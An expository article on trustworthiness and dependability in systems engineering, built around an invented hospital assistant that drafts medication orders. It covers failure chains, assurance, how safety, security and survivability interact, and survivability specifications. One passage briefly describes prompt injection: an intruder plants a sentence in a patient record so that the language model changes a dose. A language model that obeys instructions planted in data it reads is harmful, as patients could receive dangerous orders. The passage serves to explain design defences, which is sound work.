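# Trustworthiness as a Property of Whole Systems

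## Components, failures and the four properties

In systems engineering, a system is trustworthy if it deserves to be relied on to meet all its critical requirements under stated conditions. These requirements vary between systems, but for a system that can do serious damage they usually include security, reliability, safety and survivability. The definition follows Neumann's *Principled Assuredly Trustworthy Composable Architectures* (2004), a study for the US defence research agency DARPA. Neumann distinguishes trustworthiness from trust. People can trust a system because they have no alternative, are naive, or have never thought to ask whether it deserves trust. Fault-tolerance engineers call nearly the same idea dependability, and several rival definitions exist.

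### Systems, components and boundaries

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a system as an entity that interacts with other entities, including hardware, software, people and the physical world. Those other entities are the system's environment, and the system boundary separates the two. The system inside the boundary is made up of components, each of which is also a system with components of its own. This division stops where nobody can discern any further structure or has a reason to care about it.

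One invented example is a hospital assistant that drafts medication orders. It has five components. When a doctor requests a drug, a patient-record search fetches the patient's weight, allergies and current medicines. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, drafts the order. A dose checker, a short conventional program, compares the dose with permitted limits. An ordering interface displays the draft, and a pharmacist reviews it and signs or rejects it. The interface then transmits the signed order to the ward.

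The pharmacist counts as a component here because people are often part of the system, and so are their mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, trace many failures of complex systems to drawing the system's boundary around the machinery and its immediate users and leaving out the wider organisation. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied STPA, a hazard analysis method, to a machine-learning system for monitoring drug prescriptions. The analysis found previously unrecognised hazards in the combination of the technology with the people and institutions around it.

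Since the boundary is a choice, someone has to write it down. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends recording what is inside the boundary, what is environment, what is out of scope, and how the system can change during the period a safety claim covers. For the hospital assistant, the five components are inside the boundary. Patients, doctors and ward nurses are part of the environment. Whether the doctor made the right diagnosis is out of scope. The record should also include the fact that the supplier sometimes replaces the language model.

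### From fault to failure

A failure is a departure from correct service. An error is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

Suppose one outside clinic records weights in pounds, and a programming mistake makes the record search pass them on as kilograms. This fault stays dormant until the clinic refers its first patient, a child who weighs 20 kg, or 44 pounds. The assistant then contains an error, a weight of 44 kg. The language model calculates paracetamol at 15 mg per kilogram and drafts an order for 660 mg instead of the correct 300 mg. The dose checker uses the same weight and passes the draft. If the pharmacist signs it and the order goes to the ward, the error has crossed the boundary and the assistant has failed.

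The failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. When the search delivered the wrong weight to the language model, the search failed, and that failure was a fault in the assistant as a whole. Avižienis and colleagues base their account of how problems spread on this relationship. Many errors never cause a failure, because another component corrects them or because nothing uses the wrong value.

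The boundary also determines what counts as a failure. If a supplier draws it around the software alone, the 660 mg draft is a failure as soon as it appears on the pharmacist's screen. If the boundary includes the pharmacist, the draft is still an error, but a pharmacist who notices that the patient is a small child can stop it from becoming a failure. A failure rate therefore means little without a stated boundary.

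In the vocabulary of Avižienis and colleagues, a system can also fail while doing exactly what its specification requires, if the specification describes the job badly. Attacks fit into the same chain because they are malicious faults from outside the system. They can do harm only through a vulnerability, which is a fault already inside it. The language model has a vulnerability if it treats text in a patient's record as instructions, and an intruder could then attack by planting a sentence in the record to change the dose.

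### Four states and three strategies

Bloomfield and Rushby arrange these ideas in a model with four states: working, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. In their railway example, a train that develops a fault and stops has failed safely, and the operator can restore normal service by taking the train out of use. A crash is an unsafe failure. The railway can recover from that too, perhaps by revising the signalling system, but only after considerable loss.

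Engineers have three classic strategies for making systems dependable, each acting on particular moves between the states. Fault avoidance tries to prevent errors from arising. Fault tolerance finds and corrects an error before it becomes a failure. Failure management and resilience, which Bloomfield and Rushby treat as a single strategy, make failures safe where possible and provide for recovery from all of them. The right-hand column below applies these strategies to the child's weight.

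| Move between states | Strategy | In the invented hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Working to error | Fault avoidance blocks the move | The developers find the mix-up of pounds and kilograms before release |
| Error back to working | Fault tolerance | A comparison with the child's age exposes the impossible weight, and a nurse enters the right one |
| Error to safe failure, then back to working | Failure management | The assistant produces no draft, the doctor writes the order by hand, and technicians restart the service |
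| Unsafe failure back to working | Resilience | The ward treats the child for an overdose, and the hospital repairs the search and rechecks every patient from that clinic |

Dependable systems combine the strategies in proportions that depend on the technology and the harm a failure would do. Aircraft software relies on fault avoidance, which requires a thorough understanding of the design. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such understanding infeasible at present for components that use machine learning, and conclude that fault avoidance cannot be the main strategy for them. Fault tolerance suits components that are unreliable or hard to evaluate, provided the requirements are definite enough for an error to be recognisable. A maximum dose meets this condition, but "the most suitable painkiller" is too vague. Resilience assumes that some failures are acceptable, so it offers little where the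 harm would be irreversible, although the same techniques can still provide early warning from near misses.

### The four properties

Security means preventing attackers from reading information (confidentiality), altering it (integrity) or keeping authorised users from it (availability). An archive with strong encryption and strict access rules may be very secure. If it has only one server room, however, it is not survivable, because a fire there would end its service permanently.

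Reliability is the probability of correct service over a stated time or number of uses. If each use succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *n* uses all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. A system that handles 999 in 1,000 requests correctly therefore has only about a 61% chance of getting through a day of 500 requests without a mistake. Reliability also doesn't measure consequences, so a system can be reliable and unsafe. For example, a chemical plant can deliver its product on schedule for years while its waste poisons a river.

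Safety is the absence of unacceptable risk of harm to people, property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, as in ISO/IEC Guide 51. A train that stops whenever a sensor reading is doubtful may be very safe, but it will often be late. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor, but this definition doesn't limit the number of failures.

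Safety and security are easy to confuse. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, points out that Chinese engineers have long used a single word, *anquan*, for both, so a "safety risk" in a review meeting may mean a weak sensor or a hostile intruder. AI researchers also use "safety" for a wide range of harms, whatever their cause. Bloomfield and Rushby, in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), use "safety" for harm that the system may do to its environment and "security" for harm that the environment may do to the system.

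Survivability is the ability to keep delivering essential services, and to recover the rest, despite attacks, failures and accidents. The idea comes from a report that Ellison and colleagues wrote for the Software Engineering Institute in the late 1990s. SEBoK's *Survivability (glossary)* (2025), part of an online reference work for systems engineers, still uses their definition. Survivability differs from reliability because it allows a system to stop performing some of its functions. A system that drops nine of its ten functions during a flood has become unreliable, but it has survived if the tenth was the essential one. A survivable system is not necessarily secure. For example, a public file-sharing network that copies every file to thousands of home computers will survive almost any outage but keeps none of those files confidential.

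The hospital sets one requirement for its assistant under each heading. The figures are as invented as the hospital.

- Security: only staff who are treating a patient can read that patient's record or change an order through the assistant, and an attacker cannot put it out of action.
- Reliability: at least 999 requests in every 1,000 lead to a correct order on the ward within 15 minutes.
- Safety: no more than one order in a million reaches the ward with a mistake that could kill or permanently injure the patient.
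- Survivability: if the language model or the hospital network goes down, for whatever reason, staff can still order urgent medicines with a dose check and a pharmacist's review, and full service returns within four hours.

When the assistant declines to process a request, that counts against reliability but doesn't change the safety figure. The 660 mg order counts against reliability either way, and against safety only if an overdose of that size could gravely harm a 20 kg child.

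### Assurance as a bound on failure

Setting such requirements is easier than knowing that a system meets them. Assurance means justifying, with evidence and reasoning, the claim that a system will not fail in specified ways more often than a stated limit. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a harmful behaviour that occurs no more than once in a million demands, and the hospital's safety requirement has the same form. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance more loosely, as grounds for sufficient confidence that a system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. This definition sets no numerical limit, but it ties the claim to a defined scope of operation and to the whole life of the system.

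Improving a system is different from showing that it is dependable. If the supplier of the hospital's language model reduces the share of wrong drafts from 2% to 0.5%, patients benefit and the pharmacist has less to catch. But this doesn't justify claiming that dangerous orders will reach the ward less than once in a million times, because the improvement sets no limit on the remaining risk. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that higher benchmark scores and fewer hallucinations (plausible but false statements) are welcome and necessary, but not sufficient for dependability.

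Established industries require very low failure rates. Regulators require that a catastrophic failure of an airliner be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the combined operational life of all aircraft of that type. A modern type may make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes each, so the limit is roughly one failure in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). One participant in the interview study *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) develops driver-assistance systems for cars and works towards 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

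A complete claim includes both the failure rate and the assessors' confidence in it. If they are 95% confident, they should expect one in twenty such judgements to be wrong.

Testing alone cannot support claims this strong. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is only about even. Engineers would have to test for around a billion hours, or some 115,000 years, to reach the airliner figure this way. Even with 1,000 copies running side by side, they would need more than a century. The hospital's target is less demanding, but at 500 orders a day the assistant would still take five and a half years to process a million orders, and a clean record over that time would give only even odds of another million without a failure.

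Other information about a system can support a stronger prediction. Bloomfield and Rushby report that if examining a system's design has already made engineers 95% confident that it contains no faults, then *n* hours without failure make about 10*n* further hours without failure likely. Engineers can gain such confidence in the dose checker by reading its code and comparing it with its specification. They have no comparable way to gain it for the language model, because its behaviour comes from training and its inner workings are largely opaque.

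## Trustworthiness as a single requirement

The hospital has to make a single decision from its four requirements, whether to switch the assistant on. Trustworthiness is the property that would justify switching it on. Neumann describes it as being "worthy of being trusted to fulfill whatever critical requirements may be needed", and he applies the term to anything from a single component to a whole enterprise. The requirements he names are only examples, since a voting system may also need a secret ballot and a record that auditors can check.

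Neumann sets two conditions for measuring trustworthiness. The requirements must be sufficiently complete and well defined, and assessors must be able to evaluate them accurately. A requirement for "clinically sensible" drafts would fail the first condition, because two doctors could read the same draft and disagree. The hospital's limit of one dangerous order in a million is better defined but hard to evaluate accurately, because a direct check would take years of orders. Someone could still compute a figure in either case, but it would be little help in judging whether the assistant deserves to be relied on.

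### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is a property of a system, distinct from the trust that people place in it. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. One system depends on another to the extent that the other's failures would affect it, and trusts the other if someone has judged that dependence acceptable. As a rough measure, they suggest that the fewer precautions a system has against another's failures, the more it trusts the other. If the hospital removed the dose checker because the language model seldom makes mistakes, it would be trusting the model more, although the model would be no more trustworthy than before.

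People can also trust a system without realizing it. Neumann, adapting a remark by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, says that in a distributed system you have to trust components you may not know exist. If the supplier's language model looks up drug names through an outside service, the hospital is trusting that service too.

The definitions differ on whether a system can be trustworthy when nobody has shown that it is. Neumann's wording allows this because it concerns how likely the system is to meet its requirements. *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is stricter. It treats trust as a belief and trustworthiness as an ability that someone has demonstrated with evidence. On this view, an assistant that will never harm anyone is not yet trustworthy if the hospital has no good reason to believe that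 it won't. The hospital has to decide before it knows the outcome, so in practice it needs the evidence under either definition. NIST adds that trust granted without established trustworthiness contributes significantly to risk.

### Lists and open definitions

Definitions of trustworthiness also differ on whether to fix the properties in advance. Avižienis and colleagues take a middle course in defining dependability. The older definition is service that can justifiably be trusted. They add a second, the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, which gives a criterion for systems that sometimes fail, as nearly all do. They list availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability (the ability to undergo repairs and modifications) as attributes, and add confidentiality where security matters. However, each system's specification sets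 the acceptable frequency and severity of failures, and can omit an attribute. Avižienis and colleagues conclude that dependability and trustworthiness have essentially the same goals, and Neumann calls the remaining differences between his account and theirs largely academic.

*Trust in Cyberspace* (Schneider, 1999), a study by a committee of the US National Research Council, describes a trustworthy networked system as one that does what people expect, and nothing else, despite disruption, human error and attack. The committee named six dimensions of trustworthiness: correctness, reliability, security, privacy, safety and survivability. It chose the word "trustworthiness" because the existing technical terms reflected the priorities of particular professions.

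The Industrial Internet Consortium, an industry group, settled on safety, security, privacy, reliability and resilience. Buchheit (2018), in *Trustworthiness in Industrial System Design*, argues that these five are complete. He divides what needs protection into people, the environment, the system itself and its operation, and assigns at least one characteristic to each. But this doesn't show that the assigned characteristics cover every way of wronging someone. Suppose the hospital's assistant takes twice as long over patients whose records are in a foreign language. The delay may violate neither privacy nor safety, the characteristics Buchheit assigns to people, yet the hospital could reasonably find it unacceptable.

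Version 1.0 of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, which organisations adopt voluntarily, includes fairness, with harmful bias managed, among its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The other six are: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; and privacy-enhanced. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, instead defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". Stakeholders are the people and organisations with an interest in the system. Its notes list 15 characteristics, from accountability to usability, only as examples, and explain that different ones apply in different settings.

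| Source | Properties | What decides the requirements | Edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neumann | Open, with examples | Whatever the system critically needs | 2004 |
| Avižienis and colleagues | Five, plus confidentiality | The specification, which may omit some | 2004 |
| Schneider | Six | What people expect of the system | 1999 |
| Buchheit, for the consortium's list | Five | The list, with details from law, standards and practice | 2018 |
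| NIST, secure systems | Open; quotes Neumann | Stakeholders' needs, as a complete, consistent and correct set | Revision 1, November 2022 |
| ISO/IEC | Open, with 15 examples | Stakeholders' expectations | First edition, July 2022 |
| NIST, AI framework | Seven | The list, with levels left to each organisation | 1.0, under revision |

The two most recent standards in the open group have no published successor. The 2022 revision of the NIST guide, by Ross, Winstead and McEvilley, replaced a 2018 edition and was still current in July 2026. At that date ISO still listed the first edition of its vocabulary as published, with a review completed. NIST is revising the AI framework, and in April 2026 it proposed a companion profile for critical infrastructure. The profile is built on the same characteristics and is meant to help operators communicate their trustworthiness requirements to developers.

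Lists and open definitions can work together. A list helps people avoid forgetting something, and an open definition leaves room for needs that weren't foreseen when the list was written. A NIST web page gives the consortium's five properties and Neumann's open definition one after the other. The hospital could use the AI framework's seven characteristics as a checklist and then ask its pharmacists what is missing.

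### What a single verdict requires

Avižienis and colleagues call dependability an integrating concept, and Schneider calls trustworthiness "holistic and multidimensional". Anyone who accepts these descriptions has to judge all the critical properties on the same system, with the same boundary, settings and conditions of use. Suppose the dose checker has a strict setting and a lenient one. On the strict setting, the assistant meets its safety limit but sends back so many drafts that only 990 requests in 1,000 lead to a correct order in time. On the lenient setting, it reaches 999 but lets through three dangerous orders in a million. The supplier could truthfully report that the assistant has met each requirement in a test, even though neither setting meets both.

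Because trustworthiness is an integrative concept, someone must also be responsible for it across the whole system. John Thomas, a former president of the International Council on Systems Engineering, makes this point in a passage that NIST reprints. He thinks systems engineers were wrong to hand safety and privacy to specialists, who then tend to focus on building safe or private parts.

The four properties can be combined into one requirement without putting them on a single scale. Let *m*₁ to *m*₄ be an assistant's results for these properties and *t*₁ to *t*₄ the minimum acceptable results. A conjunction of thresholds passes the assistant only if *m*₁ ≥ *t*₁, *m*₂ ≥ *t*₂, *m*₃ ≥ *t*₃ and *m*₄ ≥ *t*₄. A weighted score puts the results on a single scale by averaging them, and passes the assistant if *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + *w*₃*m*₃ + *w*₄*m*₄ reaches some pass mark, where the weights *w*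 add up to 1.

The two rules can give very different results. In this invented comparison, the hospital scores two products out of 100. A product needs at least 85 on every property to pass one rule and an average of at least 85 to pass the other.

| | Security | Reliability | Safety | Survivability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 98 | 97 | 61 | 96 | 88 |
| Assistant B | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 | 86 |

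Assistant A has the higher average, but its safety is unacceptable. Only B passes on every property.

Giving safety more weight doesn't solve the problem. A's other three marks average 97, so with weight *w* on safety and the rest shared equally, A's score is 97 − 36*w*. That falls below 85 once *w* exceeds one third. But if A's safety mark were 80, still below the minimum, *w* would have to exceed 0.7 for A to fail. Each of the other properties would then have a weight of less than 0.1, and a product with no security could score about 90 by getting full marks for everything else. With thresholds, the hospital avoids this problem and doesn't have to convert a failure rate and a four-hour recovery time into marks out of 100.

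Most of the definitions fit the threshold reading. The second definition of dependability refers to an acceptable limit. For security, NIST asks that a system first meet minimum tolerable levels and then be as secure as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further gain would require a disproportionate sacrifice of money, time or performance. The AI framework is less clear. In it, NIST calls secure but unfair systems and accurate but opaque ones undesirable, which suggests that strength in one characteristic doesn't excuse weakness in another. It also asks organisations to balance trade-offs among the characteristics. These requirements are compatible if organisations make trade-offs only above the minimum levels, and a score can then help them choose between products that have all met those levels.

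Thresholds have drawbacks. If an assistant must handle 999 of 1,000 requests correctly, one that handles 998 fails, even though a short trial might not distinguish it from one that handles 999. Confidence also falls as requirements are added. If assessors are 95% confident in each of four claims, their confidence that all four are true may be as low as 80%, because the four 5% chances of being wrong can add up. To be sure of 95% confidence overall, they would need 98.75% for each claim.

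### Three hard cases

Suppose the hospital's specification limits the size of each dose but not the daily total. The assistant drafts six orders of 300 mg of paracetamol in one day for the 20 kg child. Each order meets the specification, but together they are an overdose.

None of the definitions requires us to call this assistant trustworthy. Neumann refers to the requirements that "may be needed", which include a daily limit whether or not anyone wrote it down. NIST requires the set of requirements to be complete and correct, and it counts it as a loss when a system does what its designers intended but not what its users intended. The omission is hard to find in time, however. Schneider notes that all existing methods of assurance assume that designers know what "correct" means before and during development, which he considers unrealistic. In *Toward Total-System Trustworthiness*, a 2022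 column in Communications of the ACM, Neumann observes that unexpected behaviour of the whole system sometimes reveals that its required properties were wrongly specified. The hospital, for example, could discover that the daily limit was missing when a child becomes sick.

The opposite trick is to require almost nothing. A supplier could promise only that the assistant will spell drug names correctly, keep that promise and advertise the product as trustworthy. The ISO/IEC definition allows this if the supplier can choose which stakeholders to consult or persuade them to expect little. A list helps somewhat because the supplier must address safety, but the standard for safety can still be very low. Neumann's first condition helps more because it requires a sufficiently complete set of requirements, and a promise about spelling is not enough for a system that orders medicines. The same promise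 might be nearly enough for a program that prints labels for empty shelves. Calling a product trustworthy therefore makes little sense without saying for what purpose.

General-purpose AI models are a harder case because nobody can list all their uses. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the hazards of such a model depend on how people use it, so any built-in protection has to be equally general. That protection may also need stronger assurance than protection for a single application, because it will face more demands. At a rate of one dangerous answer in a million, the hospital would get one in several years, but a model that answered a billion requests a day would produce about 1,000 daily.

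Bloomfield and Rushby propose starting from an explicit contract. They borrow a distinction from the security writer Bruce Schneier between trust in a friend asked to post a letter, which rests on knowing the friend's character, and trust in the postal service, which rests on rules, organisation and law. They consider only the second kind appropriate for AI and interpret its rules as a contract, which then serves as the system's requirements. The contract for a general-purpose model has to be generic. Their example is the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude, a list of principles such as preferring the less harmful of two answers. But for assurance they would want an external guard to enforce the contract, because training alone doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

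A generic contract can't supply the hospital's figure of one order in a million, because "less harmful" has no threshold. The model by itself still doesn't meet Neumann's first condition. That condition can be met once the hospital restricts the model to drafting medication orders, and the verdict then applies only to the assistant in that use.

### Objections to the concept

Trustworthiness depends on somebody's requirements, but once the hospital has fixed its requirements, the assistant either meets them or doesn't. The strength of a bridge is also relative to the loads it has to carry, yet whether it holds a 40-tonne lorry is a matter of fact. NIST acknowledges that judgements of adequate security depend on context and are subjective. The subjective part is deciding whose expectations count. Buchheit includes owners, employees, customers, neighbours and governments among the people who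 need to trust an industrial system, and they will not always want the same thing. The hospital's patients have the most to lose and may have had no say in any of its four requirements.

A more serious objection is that trustworthiness cannot be measured. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on measures of dependability and security. Schneider's committee recommended improving assurance without pretending to reach a quantifiable level of it, and Neumann wrote in 2022 that trustworthiness of a total system is a goal nobody can ever completely achieve with realistic assurance. One reply is that trustworthiness, as a conjunction of requirements, can be judged one requirement at a time, without a unit for the whole. ISO/IEC accepts demonstration by objective evidence as well as measurement, so a proof that the dose checker never exceeds its limits would count even though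 it isn't a rate.

That reply works less well for security. As NIST notes, people can observe that a system is insecure, but they can't conclude from any observation that an arbitrary system is secure. A fair assessment of the assistant may therefore find three requirements met and one undetermined. The hospital shouldn't count the undetermined requirement as either a pass or a failure.

Bloomfield and Rushby find the adjective "trustworthy" somewhat anthropomorphic and prefer the more neutral "dependable". People readily treat a fluent chatbot as a person and trust it as they would a friend, although nothing technical supports that trust. The definitions themselves are not anthropomorphic, since NIST applies the idea to bridges and ISO/IEC applies it to data and organisations. But a patient who hears that the hospital has a "trustworthy" assistant may still picture a conscientious person,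 regardless of how a standard defines the word.

### The narrower use of the word in AI

Bloomfield and Rushby also give "trustworthiness" a second, narrower meaning. The "trustworthiness perspective" means seeking assurance for the AI component itself through careful training, fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), internal guardrails and automated examination. The "dependability perspective", which is their own, means trusting that component as little as possible and relying on simpler systems around it. They needed a name for the first approach because they had used "dependability" for their own. AI researchers tend to say "safety" for the property they want and "trustworthiness" for the means of achieving and assuring it.

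The two perspectives are the ends of a spectrum. A system's place on it depends on how much the assurance argument for the whole system relies on claims about the AI component. This reliance is called "credit." The hospital allows at most one dangerous order in a million. If it takes no credit for the language model, it assumes that any draft could be dangerous, so the dose checker and pharmacist together may miss only one dangerous draft in a million. If it takes full credit, it gives the checks no weight, so the model itself may produce only one dangerous draft in a million.

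Bloomfield and Rushby criticise work at the full-credit end for often failing to assess realistically what harm is possible and how much confidence is needed. But they see merit in both perspectives and expect practical systems to need some of each, since a guard may also depend on AI, for example to recognise other vehicles on a road. In an intermediate position, the hospital would have evidence that at most one draft in 1,000 is dangerous. The checks could then miss one in 1,000 of those dangerous drafts, and the overall rate would still be at most one in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). The hospital would have to measure the checks' miss rate on the kinds of mistake this model makes, which may be harder to spot than a tired doctor's.

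## How the four properties support and oppose one another

The estimate of one dangerous order in a million holds only if nobody is trying to cause one. Suppose an intruder changes a child's recorded weight from 20 kg to 44 kg, the same error that confusing pounds with kilograms produced. For that patient, the checks will miss nearly every dangerous draft instead of one in 1,000. The hospital therefore can't rely on its safety figure without evidence about security.

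Neumann (2013) writes in *A Personal History of Layered Trustworthiness* that unreliable systems are not secure, insecure systems are not reliable, and human safety and survivability require both security and reliability. The first two statements are too strong if taken literally. A system full of vulnerabilities can run for years without trouble if nobody attacks it, and a crashed server discloses no records, but nobody can count on an insecure system going unattacked or an unreliable one failing without exposing data.

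### What each property needs from the others

Neumann's *Practical Architectures for Survivable Systems and Networks* (2000), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, uses the computer scientist David Parnas's definition of dependence. One component depends on another if the second's failure to meet its requirements may cause the first to fail to meet its own. Properties can depend on one another in the same sense.

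Reliability depends on security because a reliability figure assumes a normal mix of requests. If a fault affects one request in 1,000, the assistant handles 99.9% of ordinary requests correctly. An attacker who knows which request triggers the fault can send only that request, and the assistant will fail every time.

Security depends on reliability because protective mechanisms have to work whenever an attacker tries them. If the server that checks passwords crashes, the hospital can either let everyone in, which exposes the records, or keep everyone out, which denies doctors the service and may be what an attacker wanted.

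Availability belongs to both properties. Doctors may be unable to reach the assistant because an attacker is flooding it with bogus requests, a disk has failed, or Monday morning is busy. Neumann recommends specifying these cases separately but designing for them together, since spare capacity and a quick switch to a second machine can help with all three.

According to Neumann, safety depends on still more: the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system and its data, and often also reliability, timely response and correct application code. Confidentiality matters to safety because an intruder who steals a pharmacist's password can approve a lethal order.

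Neumann treats survivability as an overarching requirement supported by security, reliability and performance. He calls these weak-link properties, because one neglected part can undo the work on all the others. Dependence can also be circular, as when power companies rely on computer networks that need electricity. A hospital could create the same problem on a smaller scale by installing a backup generator that starts only on a command sent over the hospital network, which itself needs power.

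### Security-informed safety

Safety engineers long treated deliberate attack as a matter for a separate profession. They could argue that a safety system ran on purpose-built equipment with no outside connection, called an air gap. In *Security-Informed Safety: If It's Not Secure, It's Not Safe*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013) reply that the air gap is often a myth and that safety systems now use ordinary commercial computers and networks.

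They work through the consequences for a device such as an infusion pump, which delivers a drug to a patient at a set rate. They start from an outline safety case, a documented argument that the device is safe, and ask what evidence each claim needs if someone might attack the device. The hazards stay the same, since an overdose is equally dangerous whether a malicious command or a mechanical fault causes it. But the likelihood that a hazard leads to an accident may change, and so may the evidence.

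One claim is that the delivered pump is equivalent to the one the assessors examined. This normally depends on manufacturing quality and small design changes, but now the hospital also has to consider tampering during delivery. The engineers' software tools need similar scrutiny, because an attacker could corrupt a tool so that it inserts harmful code or fails to report a fault. Bloomfield and colleagues add an argument about confidentiality, because leaked design details can help someone plan an attack. They also extend the claim that the pump will remain safe, because attackers become more capable while existing protections weaken. The hospital may therefore need to replace the pump sooner than wear alone would require.

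Security also affects how much protection several safety barriers provide together. Safety and security engineers both use defence in depth, meaning multiple barriers that are as independent as possible. An attack can make these barriers fail together, as the altered weight did. Besides a correct program, the hospital therefore needs evidence that the dose checker running on its computers is the one the engineers examined, and that no intruder can edit the table of permitted doses.

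Britain's National Protective Security Authority has adopted the argument. Its *Security-informed safety* (2023) calls a safety case that leaves out the impact of security "incomplete and unconvincing". However, the slogan does not hold in reverse. A pump perfectly protected against intruders can still kill a patient if its designers got the flow rate wrong.

### Four relations between safety and security

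Safety and security can be related in four ways: conditional dependence, reinforcement, conflict and independence. The relation can differ from one requirement or design feature to another, so one product can contain all four.

In a conditional dependence, a system is safe only if some security condition holds. Guidance from the University of York describes a vehicle that detects obstacles with laser sensors. If an attacker sends false data to the component that sets the vehicle's speed, the vehicle can crash into an obstacle that its sensors detected correctly.

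Two properties reinforce each other when one measure improves both. For example, an infusion pump can check a cryptographic seal on its software each time it starts. This detects changes caused by either a failing memory chip or an intruder. A simple checksum, a number computed from the software's contents, would catch most accidental damage, but an intruder could alter the software and compute a new checksum to match.

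Two properties conflict when a measure that improves one damages the other. Suppose the hospital's drug store has an electric lock. If the door unlocks when the power fails, people inside can escape from a fire, but a thief can get in by cutting the power. If it stays locked, the drugs are protected, but people inside may be trapped. Designers can avoid most of this conflict with a lock that stays closed from the outside and a mechanical handle that always opens it from the inside. A nurse who needs a drug during a power cut still can't get in, so someone must keep a key nearby.

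Two properties are independent when a change in one does not affect the other. If a competitor steals a factory's paint formula, the theft harms the owner but does not make the mixing machine more dangerous. Engineers have to check for independence in each case, because stolen information may also show an attacker how to control the machine.

Zhao gives examples of safety features that create security problems, including remote diagnostic connections, emergency maintenance passwords and over-the-air software updates. All three help engineers deal with faults quickly but also give intruders another way in. Zhao also cites a systematic review which found that researchers have concentrated on how security affects safety and still lack models that explicitly represent effects in both directions.

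### Surviving an attack that succeeds

The internet has no central administration or common security policy, and nobody knows everything connected to it. No amount of hardening can make a system on such a network invulnerable, according to the abstract of a Software Engineering Institute report by Ellison and colleagues, as given in ResiliNetsWiki's annotated bibliography *Survivability*. The system's designers should therefore plan for intrusions that succeed.

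The report groups the necessary strategies under resistance, recognition, recovery, and adaptation and evolution. In the hospital, resistance includes access rules that keep strangers away from patient records. Recognition could be an alarm that sounds when the weights of 40 patients change in one night. To recover, staff switch to another way of ordering medicines while technicians restore the records from a clean copy. Adaptation means closing the route the intruder used so the same attack doesn't work again.

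In *A Comparative Analysis of Network Dependability, Fault-tolerance, Reliability, Security, and Survivability*, Al-Kuwaiti, Kyriakopoulos and Hussein (2009) say that to plan recovery, designers must first divide services into essential and non-essential ones, then set priorities and minimum service levels for use under attack. Sometimes a system survives by giving up a service. For example, the Willow architecture (Knight, Heimbigner and colleagues, 2001) disables the vulnerable parts of a network when it detects or predicts a threat.

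### Survivability as a specification

The term "essential services" is too vague to test. In *On the Definition of Survivability*, Knight and Sullivan (2000) argue that reliability and availability don't meet the needs of critical information systems because neither makes reduced service an explicit requirement. They ask for a precise statement of which reduced services are acceptable, in what circumstances each is most useful, and for what fraction of the time. Their 2003 paper with Elisabeth Strunk keeps these three elements and formally defines a system as survivable if it complies with its survivability specification.

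The hospital could write the following specification for its assistant. The required shares are cumulative, so time spent on a better service also counts towards the rows below it.

| Service | How staff order medicines | When acceptable | Required share of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The assistant drafts any order, and the dose checker and pharmacist check it | Always | At least 99% |
| Form | The doctor fills in a form, and the dose checker and pharmacist check it | The language model is down or may be compromised | At least 99.9% on full or form |
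| Urgent only | The doctor uses a ward laptop with its own dose checker and a recent copy of weights and allergies, and a pharmacist reviews the order by telephone | The hospital network is down | At least 99.99% on any of the three |

The specification also limits how the assistant moves between full and reduced service. Staff must have a reduced service within five minutes of a breakdown and full service again within four hours. Before full service resumes, pharmacists must copy all orders from the laptops into the main record, or a patient could receive the same drug twice.

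These figures allow about 88 hours a year below full service, including about nine hours when the form is also unavailable. Staff may be without any acceptable service for at most 53 minutes a year.

A product that gives full service 99.95% of the time and nothing otherwise would fail the specification, because it would leave the wards with no way to order medicines for more than four hours a year. A second product that gives full service only 99.2% of the time would meet all three of the required shares if it fell back on the form for 0.75% of the time and the laptops for 0.045%. The wards would then have no service for the remaining 0.005%, or about 26 minutes a year. Anyone comparing only the availability of full service would still choose the first product.

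Al-Kuwaiti and colleagues doubt that survivability, reliability, dependability and fault tolerance are very different concepts, since all four require a system to do its job. But they agree with Knight and Sullivan that reliability doesn't explicitly allow for reduced service.

Estimating the percentages is a harder problem. Engineers can estimate how often disks fail, but Al-Kuwaiti and colleagues argue that threats caused by human intent can't be modelled with probabilities. Although the hospital can check after a year whether it had 99% full service, it can't promise the same for next year if a determined attacker might appear.

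In *Network Survivability Modeling and Quantification*, Heegaard and Trivedi present a measure that avoids this problem by assuming that the failure has already happened. Analysts record the level of service just before the failure, just after it and at a later time, along with how long full recovery takes. For example, the hospital might disconnect its network in a drill and find that orders fall from 20 an hour to none, reach six an hour when the laptops are running, and return to 20 after three hours. The result doesn't depend on how often networks fail, so it can't show whether such failures are rare enough. The hospital needs both kinds of figure, because a yearly share alone would permit a single breakdown of more than three days, which the four-hour limit rules out.

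### When extra copies help an intruder

Backup copies are the usual way to survive a breakdown, but they can make a system less secure. Neumann warns that replicating a mechanism also replicates its vulnerabilities, and that using different mechanisms introduces different vulnerabilities.

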